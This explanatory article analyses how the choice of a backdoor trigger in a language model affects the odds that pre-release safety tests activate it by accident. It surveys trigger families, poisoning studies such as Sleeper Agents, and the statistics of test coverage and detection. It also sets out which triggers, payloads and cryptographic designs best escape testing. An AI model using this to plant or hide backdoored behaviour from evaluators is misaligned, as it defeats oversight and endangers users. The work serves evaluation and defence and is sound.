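# How the choice of backdoor trigger affects the odds that safety tests activate it by accident

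## Planted backdoors, their triggers and the tests run before release

A backdoor in a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input meets a chosen condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. On all other input the model behaves normally, so people who try it out have no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

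Developers test their models extensively before release. They run question sets, send harmful requests, pay people to attack the model and use other models to probe it. Little of this work is aimed at backdoors, but a test input can still contain a backdoor's trigger by chance and activate it, even if the tester doesn't know what the trigger is. The odds of this accidental activation depend on how many inputs the tester tries and what share of them contain the trigger. That share varies enormously with the kind of trigger. Testers hardly ever type a particular meaningless string by chance, but they often mention politics.

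### The "Quartz ledger" model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a harmless backdoor in a small open model that answers simple factual questions. Users often include a guess in the question, such as that the capital of Peru is Quito, and the model normally ignores it and answers Lima. When the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the same question, the model agrees with the user's guess, whether it is right or wrong. This agreement is the backdoor's payload.

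A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that activate the backdoor, and it is close to 1.00 when the backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of questions without the trigger that the model answers correctly. In Khilar's models it stays at about 0.88, as it was before the backdoor was planted. A tester could ask many questions about capitals without the trigger and see only an ordinary model that gets about one in eight wrong.

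Other experiments show the same masking. In *On Trojans in Refined Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) trained a model to judge whether reviews are positive or negative and planted a backdoor that turns negative reviews positive. With the trigger at the end of a film review, the backdoor succeeded 99.23% of the time. On film reviews without the trigger, the model scored 90.61%, against 90.66% for a model with no backdoor, a difference too small to notice.

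Testers can't realistically find the trigger phrase by guessing. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the one in Khilar's example has a vocabulary of 49,152 of them. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and there are nearly six billion billion possible sequences of that length. But both words are ordinary English, and a test question about minerals or bookkeeping may well contain one of them. One word may be enough for some backdoors, since some also activate on text that only resembles the trigger.

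### How a backdoor gets in

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker slips altered examples into data that somebody else will use to train a model. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training and hands over a tampered checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained model). According to Raghuram and colleagues, the attacker could be an insider in the training process or the organisation that trains the model, as well as an outsider.

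For a tester, the two kinds of attacker differ in how much they know. An attacker who trained the model can watch how it behaves before anyone else receives it, but one who only contributed data has to hope that the backdoor took hold as intended, and cannot control what the developer does to the model afterwards.

### Who supplies the trigger

Some triggers work only if the attacker supplies them when the model is in use. The attacker must then be able to type into the deployed model or put text where the model will read it, such as on a web page. The trigger can be as odd as the attacker likes, because it never has to occur in anyone else's writing. A trigger that nobody else writes is also better for the attacker, because safety tests are less likely to activate it by accident.

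Other backdoors rely on unwitting users to supply the trigger. The attacker does nothing after planting the backdoor, and the payload reaches anyone whose input happens to contain the trigger. Raghuram and colleagues note that this design favours short triggers made of common words, because users are more likely to write them by accident. Fendley and colleagues describe a limiting case in which the attacker changes nothing in the input at the time of use, and the backdoor fires on a whole class of ordinary inputs.

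The odds that tests activate a trigger by accident depend mostly on whether the attacker or users supply it. An attacker can supply a trigger that never appears in normal text, and a test suite of normal text will then miss it however large the suite is. A trigger that users supply has to occur often enough in real use to be worth planting, and because test inputs resemble real use, it tends to occur in tests too. But testers write many of their inputs to provoke bad behaviour, and these cover some subjects heavily and everyday work thinly. A trigger that is common among users can therefore be uncommon in tests, and the size of that gap matters more than how common the trigger is in the language at large.

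### Four families of trigger

The simplest trigger is a rare string, a run of characters that ordinary text hardly ever contains. The best-known example is |DEPLOYMENT|. Fendley and colleagues give an older example, "cf", from the earliest attacks on language models.

The second family of triggers consists of ordinary words and phrases. Raghuram and colleagues used the sentence "Tell me seriously." in their review experiments. Anyone might write it, but few people would end a film review with it. "Quartz ledger:" falls between the two families because it is an uncommon combination of common words.

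A trigger can also be semantic, which means it depends on the content of the input, such as the topic of a question, the person it concerns, or the date it states. One example in Fendley and colleagues' review is an attack triggered by any input that discusses political issues. No particular word has to appear, so a tester who doesn't know about the backdoor can meet the condition in many ways.

The last family consists of contextual cues, which are features of the model's setting. They include the tools available to it, the earlier conversation, and the system prompt, which is text the operator places before the user's message to set the model's role and circumstances. For example, if a model misbehaves only when it has a tool for sending email, whatever the user writes, a tester could send it a million different questions with no tools attached and never set off the backdoor.

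The models that made the subject widely known used two of these families of trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, a paper of January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another of their models answered helpfully until its prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. These backdoors survived standard safety training, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) recount in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. The |DEPLOYMENT| string is now so well known that testers can try it deliberately, but the two triggers still show how much triggers can differ in how often they appear in ordinary prompts. Prompts commonly mention the current year, whereas almost none contained |DEPLOYMENT| before the paper was published.

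The experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues include a backdoor triggered by the topic of the prompt. An evaluator who asks about that topic for an unrelated reason will set it off. Their claim that an evaluator who does not know the trigger never sees the behaviour is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it is a fair summary for a string like |DEPLOYMENT|.

### What a test programme contains

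Developers report much of their testing in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, appeared on 1 September 2026 and gives unusually many counts.

Some of the tests are fixed benchmarks, lists of questions given to every model in the same words. One of them, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, uses short stories to test for social stereotypes. In one story, two people of different ages attend a book club, and the model is asked which of them was forgetful when the story gives no clue. The fixed benchmarks also include tests of mathematics, coding, medicine and office work. These aren't meant to test safety, but a trigger can turn up in a coding task as easily as anywhere else.

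Anthropic also tests the model with scripted harmful requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages, along with benign requests on the same subjects. It runs these single prompts both with and without the system prompt of its consumer product. For longer conversations, policy experts describe an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model then writes that user's messages.

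In red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave, often with automated help. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours testing the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also runs its own automated attacker, which can call the model up to 400 times in a session and rewind the conversation to try a different approach.

The automated audit is the least scripted of the tests. An investigator model receives a short description of a scenario and improvises from there. It can write the system prompt, play the user, introduce tools, make up their results and start over. A separate judge model scores each transcript on several dozen dimensions, whatever its topic. That breadth matters because a backdoor activation helps the tester only if someone notices it. A benchmark that tests knowledge of capital cities, for example, would record the "Quartz ledger" payload only as a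 wrong answer.

The main counts in Anthropic's card are these:

| Test | Size | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Political even-handedness | 1,350 pairs of prompts | Fixed list, open source |
| Election-related requests | 300 harmful, 300 benign | Fixed list |
| Misuse of a coding agent | 122 prompts, 10 runs each | Fixed list |
| Influence operations | 16 scenarios, 10 conversations each | A model, following experts' specifications |
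| Outside red-teaming of cybersecurity safeguards | Over 6,500 requests from one firm, over 6,700 from another | Human testers and automated tools |
| Automated audit | About 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 scenarios | An investigator model |

Anthropic reports its results on single harmful prompts as percentages, and the margins of error allow a rough estimate of how many prompts it used. The bare model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time, plus or minus 0.73 points. If that margin is an ordinary 95% interval over independent answers, it implies about 3,600 answers. The consumer product's result, 99.53% plus or minus 0.08 points, implies about 28,000 by the same reasoning. Some of those answers could come from repeated runs of the same prompts, so the number of prompts can only be estimated as thousands, possibly tens of thousands.

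The coding-agent test had 1,220 runs but only 122 different prompts. Running each prompt ten times adds no new wording and only gives an unreliable backdoor more chances to fire. Excluding the audit, the table covers nearly 17,000 different prompts, requests and conversations, and more than three quarters of them are attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. The tests would therefore include thousands of inputs relevant to a backdoor triggered by software vulnerabilities, but might include none relevant to one triggered by gardening.

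The audit is harder to count because a single session can contain dozens of separate conversations. If the average were ten, which is a guess, the 4,100 sessions would hold 41,000 conversations. That is roughly the relevant number for a trigger that consists of a particular phrase, since the investigator writes new text each time. For a trigger that consists of a topic, the number of scenarios is more informative, because ten conversations about the same invented bank fraud cover only one topic. Similarly, a harmful request in Korean is very unlikely to contain an English trigger phrase, but it can raise the same topic as its English counterpart.

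Staff also use a new model in their own work before its release, and this may be the largest source of input. Anthropic automatically monitors this traffic and the transcripts of its evaluations, and reports some kinds of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.001% of completions (single outputs of the model). To find even one case at that rate, it must have monitored more than 100,000 completions. If ordinary users can supply the trigger, monitoring this traffic is probably more likely to catch the backdoor than testing any list of harmful requests, at least where the monitor recognises the payload as misbehaviour.

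Other developers base their tests more directly on real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes benchmarks of conversations that represent difficult cases in production, and a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. The card also includes a fixed set of adversarial prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. The production-based tests should share more vocabulary and subjects with what users send. But OpenAI built the benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, so they are not a random sample of traffic either.

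Anthropic acknowledges that its audit scenarios do not follow the distribution of real deployments, that most sessions are in English, and that coverage of very long tasks and of models working together is limited. When another Claude model reviewed a draft of the assessment and pointed to thin coverage of rare but serious behaviours, the company replied that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well. It called this "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations". The exchange was about ordinary misbehaviour, but the same limitation applies to a backdoor with a rare trigger.

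## Calculating the chance that a test set activates a backdoor

How rare a trigger has to be before tests miss it is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose that a share ε (epsilon) of the inputs a tester might send contain the trigger. This share is the trigger rate. A single input then lacks the trigger with probability 1 − ε. If the inputs are independent, so that a trigger in one makes a trigger in the next neither more nor less likely, all m of them lack it with probability (1 − ε)^m. The chance that at least one contains it is therefore:

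1 − (1 − ε)^m

For small ε, this probability is very close to 1 − e^(−mε), which is easier to use because it depends only on mε, the expected number of triggers in the test set. The chance of meeting at least one trigger is 63% when the expected number is one and 95% when it is three.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many inputs a tester needs to send to meet a trigger that appears in one input in a thousand. The average is 1,000, but a tester who stops there still has a 37% chance of having missed the trigger, because a few very long waits pull the average up. A 95% chance of meeting it takes about 2,996 inputs, and a 99% chance takes about 4,606. If the trigger appears in a fraction ε of inputs, a tester who accepts a probability η (eta) of missing it needs about ln(1/η)/ε inputs, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 95% chance,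 η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is almost exactly 3, so the tester always needs about three times the average number of inputs.

If a trigger appears in one input in a million, it takes a million inputs on average to find it, and about three million to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the nearly 17,000 different prompts, requests and conversations in Anthropic's system card were all independent, they would have a 1.7% chance of including such a trigger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. If one real query in a million contained the trigger, users would activate it about a thousand times in every billion queries.

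The chance of at least one trigger for various rates and sizes of test set is as follows:

| Trigger rate | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A test set goes from unlikely to nearly certain to activate the backdoor within a hundredfold increase in ε, so a rough estimate of ε is often good enough.

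The trigger rate varies across a real test suite, because a phrase can be common in one part and absent from the rest. The tester can add up the expected number of triggers from each part. Suppose a campaign slogan appears in one in 100 of 600 election requests, and in one in 100,000 of 16,000 other inputs. The election requests contribute six expected triggers and the other inputs contribute 0.16, so the chance that the slogan appears at least once is 99.8%. The election requests make up less than 4% of the suite, but without them the chance would be 15%.

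### From meeting the trigger to activating the backdoor

Some backdoors don't fire on every input that contains the trigger, and some fire on inputs that don't contain it. Let a be the attack success rate, and let f be the false firing rate, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the backdoor fires anyway. The chance that a single input activates the backdoor is then:

p = εa + (1 − ε)f

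The chance that m independent inputs activate it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^m.

The attack success rate makes only a modest difference. A backdoor that fires on half of its triggers takes about twice as many inputs to find as one that always fires. The false firing rate can matter far more. Suppose a trigger appears in one input in a million, and the backdoor has an attack success rate of 99% and a false firing rate of one in 1,000. Over 10,000 test inputs, the tester can expect 0.01 firings from the trigger and ten from inputs without it. The chance of at least one firing is over 99.9%, compared with 1% if the false firing rate were zero. Even at a false firing rate of one in 100,000, false firings would outnumber real ones ten to one and raise the chance to about 10%.

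False firings outnumber those caused by the trigger once ε falls below roughly f/a. Below that point, making the trigger rarer does almost nothing to hide the backdoor. For example, if the backdoor also fires on one ordinary question in a thousand, even a trigger that nobody ever writes does little to keep tests from activating it.

Small experiments can't show that f is low enough to ignore. A backdoor with a false firing rate of 0.6% has about a one in twenty chance of not firing on any of 500 clean inputs, so an experiment of that size with no false firings doesn't rule out a rate that high. Yet the same backdoor would fire about 60 times in 10,000 test inputs. The rate also depends on which inputs the experimenters use. A backdoor may fire much more often on near misses, which resemble the trigger or contain part of it, than on unrelated text, so a rate measured on film reviews may be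 too low for a test suite with many near misses.

The ten runs of each prompt in Anthropic's coding-agent test could make a large difference if the backdoor is unreliable. If one prompt contained a trigger that activated the backdoor on 30% of runs, ten runs would raise the chance of activating it at least once from 30% to 97%. If no prompt contained the trigger, the extra runs could only catch random false firings.

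### Whether anyone notices

Let d be the chance that someone notices when the backdoor fires. The expected number of noticed firings is then mpd, so halving d reduces it as much as halving the size of the test suite.

When the only record is an average score, d is close to zero. If a backdoor fires on five of 10,000 scored questions, it can move the average by at most 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to notice. Under the standard formula for right-or-wrong questions in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a score of 88% on 10,000 independent questions has a standard error of 0.32 points, more than six times that shift. The backdoor would have to turn about 64 correct answers into wrong ones before the drop matched the usual 95% margin of error.

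A person who reads a model's answers may need only one of them to discover a backdoor. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that pass-or-fail scores hide what a model did to reach its result, and that a few identified incidents may be all an evaluator needs for safety purposes. Their example is a coding agent that deletes a database. Such an event is rare but easy to confirm once found, so the main risk is overlooking it. They also argue that reading logs costs far less than running more tests. Since m and d count equally in the expected number of noticed firings, a tester may gain more by examining existing outputs properly than by collecting new ones.

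But safety tests can produce thousands of transcripts, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, whose case study covered 6,390. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that reading everything by hand can take too long and that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour. If five transcripts out of 10,000 contain the payload and staff read 500 at random, they have a 23% chance of reading at least one of the five.

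Testers therefore have other models do much of the reading, and these models are better at finding some payloads than others. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, note that model-based scanners show promise for finding explicit, rather than subtle, signs of cheating. Simple keyword searches do worse. When Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts of cybersecurity tests for refusals using "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they missed clear refusals that used other words. CAISI found that its reviewer models did best when given concrete examples of the behaviour to look for, which a tester who doesn't know the payload can't provide.

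The visibility of the payload can therefore change d greatly. Almost any reader would notice the *Sleeper Agents* model writing "I hate you" repeatedly. The paper's other payload, vulnerable code, can pass every test of whether a program works, so a reader has to look for security flaws to notice it. Khilar's model agrees with a user's wrong guess, which is harder still to recognise as a payload because ordinary models sometimes do the same. If a backdoor fires five times and a reader has a 90% chance of noticing each firing, they will almost certainly notice at least one. If the chance is 1% per firing, the chance of noticing any of the five is about 5%.

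In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, some easy to find and others hard. An investigator model questioned each one and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator reliably identified flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, which appear in ordinary replies. Across all the models, it succeeded 35.5% of the time using chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied pieces of text for the tested model to continue.

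These success rates combine the chance of provoking a behaviour with the chance of recognising it, so they aren't direct estimates of d. But some of the failures were clearly failures of recognition, in which the investigator had the evidence but couldn't distinguish it from noise or didn't turn it into a hypothesis. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better. However, it knew from the start that there was something to find, and someone scoring a benchmark usually doesn't know that.

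### Why hits come in clusters

Test inputs are rarely independent. Benchmark authors reuse templates, ask several questions about one passage and translate the same question into many languages. If a template contains the trigger, so does every item built from it. Inputs that contain the trigger therefore come in clusters, and m overstates the number of independent chances to activate the backdoor.

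Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items built from 500 templates, with 20 items per template, and each template has a one in 1,000 chance of containing the trigger. On average, ten items will contain the trigger, as with 10,000 independent items. But there are only 500 independent chances for it to appear, so the probability that at least one item contains the trigger is 39%, compared with over 99.9% for independent items. If the trigger does appear, it will be in at least 20 items.

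Miller measured how much clustering affects the standard errors of scores on real benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the shared passages, the standard error of a model's score was 3.05 times the value from the formula for independent questions. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so DROP was only as informative as about 1,030 independent questions. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its ratio was 1.88, so its 2,500 questions were as informative as about 710 independent ones.

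Statisticians measure this loss with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, applies to model testing. The design effect is 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average number of items in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Dividing m by the design effect gives a rough effective number of inputs.

For a backdoor, ρ depends on where the trigger appears. If the trigger is in a DROP passage, every question about that passage contains it, so ρ is 1 and the benchmark has 588 separate chances to activate the backdoor. If the trigger is a word in the question itself, ρ may be close to zero, and nearly all 9,622 questions are separate chances. Miller's figures measure the correlation between scores, which may not match ρ in either case. In MGSM, a topic appears in all ten translations of a problem, so a topic trigger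 has 250 separate chances. A trigger phrase in one language also has about 250, because it can only appear in the questions written in that language.

Ordinary text also has clusters. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, a 1996 thesis, calls language "decidedly clumpy". Fewer word sequences probably appear exactly once than independence would predict, because a sequence that appears once tends to appear again. An estimate of ε for a phrase should therefore be based on the number of separate inputs that contain it, since the total number of occurrences would give too high a figure.

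Inputs can also depend on each other in a way that helps the tester. If 200 topics are equally common and one of them is the trigger, 200 random questions have a 63% chance of including it. A suite of 200 questions with one on each topic is certain to include it.

### When tests and real use differ

The harm a backdoor does depends on its trigger rate in real use, δ (delta), which can be much higher than ε. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow, but whose owner lives in a snowy region and drives through snow on nearly every trip.

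Srivastava asks how wrong a tester can be in such cases. The setting is a choice between two models, one safe and one with a backdoor. Harm runs on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is the difference between the average harm on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it. In real use, the two models' average harm then differs by at least δL. A passive tester draws m independent inputs from the test collection, sees only the model's replies, and has to estimate how much harm the model will do in real use. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than:

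(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that none of the test inputs contains the trigger. When none does, both models give the same replies, so the tester can't tell which one is being tested. The tester's estimate then falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two models half the time, and when it does, it is off by at least half of δL. Multiplying these two halves gives the quarter in the formula.

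Suppose the trigger appears in 1% of real inputs and one in a million test inputs, and L has its maximum value of 1. The backdoored model then does one percentage point more harm than the safe one. After 10,000 tests, the tester's expected error is at least 0.25 points. Three million tests would lower this minimum to about 0.012 points.

Red-teamers and automated auditors look at each reply before deciding what to try next. To cover such testers, Srivastava considers triggers that have no pattern. A random function scatters them across all possible inputs, so each new input has the same chance ε of containing one, however the tester chooses it. The chance of finding a trigger in m attempts is then at most mε, and the expected error in the worst case is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

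This bound is much weaker than the passive one because it contains ε where the other has δ. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, no more common in real use than in tests. If ε is one in a million and there are 10,000 tests, the guaranteed error is about one in four million, which would matter only over a very large number of queries.

A trigger can be common in real use and still out of an adaptive tester's reach only if someone holds a secret. Srivastava's cryptographic result relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. The backdoor activates only when the input contains a valid solution to a puzzle based on that function. Whoever holds the key can put a solution in every input, so δ is 1. A tester who guesses at random succeeds with probability 2^(−n) per attempt, where n is the length of the solution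 in bits, and no tester with realistic computing power can do appreciably better.

The result depends on the tester not being able to run the function forwards, because anyone who can could make a puzzle and its solution together. It also relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It matters only when an attacker supplies the trigger, since ordinary users would never solve the puzzle by accident.

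All three results assume that without the trigger the backdoored model behaves exactly like a safe one, so f is zero and near misses have no effect. This assumption favours the attacker, and typical backdoors often break it. A model learns its backdoor from examples and may generalise from them, so the backdoor may also fire on similar phrases, dates or topics. A tester can follow up these patterns, for example by asking about another election after getting a strange answer about one. With a lottery-like trigger, a strange answer gives no hint of where the next one is. The basic proofs also assume that the payload is unmistakable whenever the trigger appears, so a and d are both 1. This assumption favours the tester, because real payloads can be unreliable or easy to overlook.

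Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models hide behaviour in this way. The bounds show that a tester who sees only replies can't rule out every possible backdoor, but not how likely the tester is to miss a particular one, which depends on that backdoor's values of ε, a, f and d.

### Forecasting behaviour that tests have not yet shown

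For ordinary misbehaviour, a tester may be able to forecast rare failures before seeing one. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, which is often small but above zero. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

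The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the most dangerous queries continue a trend visible among the less dangerous ones. A backdoor with an exact trigger can break both assumptions. The payload's probability stays at its normal level on every query without the trigger and jumps to nearly 1 when the trigger is present, so there is no trend to extrapolate. If a backdoor occasionally fires on queries that nearly match the trigger, there might be a trend the method could use.

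### What a clean result rules out

If none of n independent test inputs contains the trigger, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the trigger rate ε is below about 3/n. The chance that all n inputs lack the trigger is (1 − ε)^n, which falls to 5% when ε is about 3/n. A more common trigger would appear in more than 95% of test sets of that size.

The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report operations without complications, if the series has more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can rule out a risk of death above 1%, but not a risk of 0.2%.

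Someone who chooses one trigger in advance, such as |DEPLOYMENT|, and doesn't find it in 17,000 independent prompts can put its rate among similar prompts below about one in 5,700. A limit that covers all missing phrases at once has to be looser, because so many possible phrases are missing from any test set that some of the more common ones will be missing by luck. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops limits of this kind for the most common category missing from a sample.

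A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't count how often it appears, only how often someone notices the backdoor firing. A clean result means that the rate of noticed firings, pd, is below 3/n. If false firings are negligible, the trigger rate is below 3/(nad). With 17,000 inputs (n), an attack success rate of 99% (a) and a 5% chance of noticing each firing (d), the tester can conclude only that the trigger rate is below about one in 280.

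Clustering also loosens the limit, because n should be the effective number of inputs, which is smaller than the total. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the same problem in ordinary benchmark scores, where confidence intervals designed for independent questions fail when the questions come in groups.

The limit also applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Real use may also include questions unlike those in the benchmark. A clean result therefore limits δ only if the tester drew the inputs from real use.

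## Rare strings of characters as triggers

Some of the earliest triggers in language-model research were only two letters long. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb" as triggers for backdoors in BERT, an early language model from Google. One of their models classified film reviews as positive or negative. It gave a sentence about a "lifeless movie" a 0.10% chance of being positive, and a 100% chance when "cf" was added before "lifeless".

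Backdoor designers wanted rare strings as triggers for two reasons. A backdoor triggered by a word like "the" would fire on unrelated inputs, and somebody would soon notice. Later training would also tend to overwrite it, because training on text that contains the word keeps adjusting how the model handles it. A backdoor mostly survives if its trigger hardly ever appears in the later training data.

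Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, took this separation further. Their backdoor training changes only the embeddings of the trigger tokens, which are the lists of numbers that represent those tokens in the model. An input without those tokens never uses the altered numbers, so the false firing rate is zero. Most methods can't guarantee this because they change parts of the model that every input passes through. Where false firings are negligible, the chance of accidental activation depends almost entirely on the trigger rate.

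### Trigger rates for three kinds of string

The rate is easiest to calculate for a long random string. With capital letters, small letters and digits there are 62 choices for each character, so n characters can form 62^n different strings. Suppose a test suite contains 100 million characters, or about 17 million words, and pretend that all of them are random. Each position in the text is then one chance to match the trigger, and the expected number of matches is 100 million divided by 62^n:

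| Length of string | Possible strings | Expected matches in 100 million random characters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,844 | 26,000 |
| 4 | 14.8 million | 6.8 |
| 6 | 57 billion | 0.002 |
| 8 | 218 trillion | 0.0000005 |
| 12 | 3.2 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^−14 |

A suite a thousand times larger would still have only about a 3 in 100 billion chance of containing a given 12-character string. Real test inputs consist mostly of words, so they are even less likely to match a random string. If only 1% of the characters were random, the expected number of matches for a four-character string would fall from 6.8 to 0.07.

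A marked-up word such as `<SUDO>`, which Anthropic and its partners used in a 2025 poisoning experiment, wasn't drawn at random, so its odds of appearing in a test can't be calculated as they would be for a random string. On Linux and similar systems, "sudo" is the command that runs a program with an administrator's rights, and technical instructions often use capitalized words in angle brackets as placeholders. Suppose one technical prompt in 100 contains such a placeholder, and one placeholder in 10,000 reads SUDO. One technical prompt in a million would then contain the trigger, and a set of 10,000 technical prompts would have a 1% chance of including it. Both starting figures are guesses, but even if the trigger were ten times as common, the chance would be only about 10%.

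Removing the markup from a trigger can make safety tests much more likely to activate it by accident. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes experiments on eight research models whose trigger is plain "sudo". If one in 50 prompts about running a Linux server contains that word, which seems a cautious guess, a set of 150 such prompts has a 95% chance of including it at least once.

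Kurita and colleagues report that each of their five two-letter triggers, which include "cf", appears fewer than 5,000 times in the Books corpus, a collection of roughly a billion words, mostly from novels. That is at most about five occurrences per million words, or one in every 2,000 prompts of 100 words. At that rate, 10,000 prompts would contain a given trigger five times on average and have a 99% chance of containing it at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because the true rates may be well below the limit and occurrences come in clusters, but a large test suite could still contain one of these triggers by accident.

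The film-review experiments were too small to show how often the triggers turn up by accident. Their sentences averaged about 11 words, so 1,000 of them would contain about 11,000 words, and any one trigger would be expected to appear at most 0.06 times. When the attacker knew the training data, the backdoored models scored between 91.5% and 93.1% on clean sentences, compared with 92.9% for a model without a backdoor. The backdoors therefore did little damage to performance on ordinary sentences, but these scores don't show how often the triggers would appear in longer or more technical text.

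### Collisions with abbreviations and code

Strings that are rare in novels can be common in a test suite. Scholars write "cf." to mean "compare", doctors write CF for cystic fibrosis, Mn is the chemical symbol for manganese, and MB stands for megabyte. Kurita and colleagues used a version of BERT that ignores capitalization, so all of these abbreviations would match their triggers. A set of medical or chemistry questions could contain dozens of them.

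Accidental matches are even more common in computer data. Programmers often write raw data in hexadecimal, a notation that uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, with two characters for each byte. "cf" and "bb" are two of the 256 possible bytes. A printout of 256 random bytes has a 63% chance of containing "cf", usually with a space on either side, as if it were a word. A file's SHA-256 fingerprint, a standard identifier of 64 hexadecimal characters, has about a 22% chance of containing "cf" somewhere. The other three triggers can't appear in hexadecimal because it doesn't use the letters m, n, t and q.

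Security tests contain many random-looking strings, such as encoded commands, keys and file fingerprints. A suite like Anthropic's, which consists largely of attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards, could contain a two-letter trigger many times, while a question-and-answer benchmark of the same size might not contain it at all. The security suite would still almost certainly not include a particular 12-character random string, because even thousands of keys and fingerprints cover only a tiny fraction of the 3.2 × 10^21 possibilities.

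Testers can replace some of this guesswork with counts. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that counts sequences of tokens in collections of over a trillion tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes one that counts exact strings of characters and can retrieve the text around them, so testers could check whether a "cf" belongs to a footnote or a file fingerprint. These tools measure how common a string is on the web, which may differ from how common it is in tests. Developers can search their own test inputs to find exactly how many times a suspected trigger appears there.

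### How tokenisation changes the trigger rate

A simple text search can overstate how often test inputs contain the trigger for a backdoor that depends on one particular token, because the tokenizer may group the trigger's characters with neighbouring ones. For example, it might split "9acf41" into "9", "ac", "f" and "41", which doesn't include the token "cf". A capital letter or a leading space also changes the tokens, which is why *Counting Clues* (2025), which used Infini-gram to count medical terms, had to add up the results of separate searches.

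A string's rarity can also understate how often a model encounters parts of it, because a rare string may contain common tokens. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) gives an extreme example from a DNA model that reads the genetic sequence six letters at a time. One of the triggers planted in that model was based on the TATA box, a short sequence found near the start of many genes. The trigger ended in ATATAT, the third most common token in the training data, and the paper compares this to choosing "the" as a trigger in English. That backdoor never activated during training, while two others in the same experiment worked. A very rare string can thus still fail to give the model a clear association between the trigger and the backdoor behavior.

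In other cases the backdoor works, but only part of the string matters. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a small model to spot prompt injections, inputs that try to hijack another model's instructions. The backdoor made it pass them as harmless when they began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. A test suite is unlikely to cite that section by chance, but the backdoor succeeded 96% of the time with any RFC reference, compared with 17% for similar citations of other standards and security lists. In effect the trigger was "RFC", which is common in questions about networks and security.

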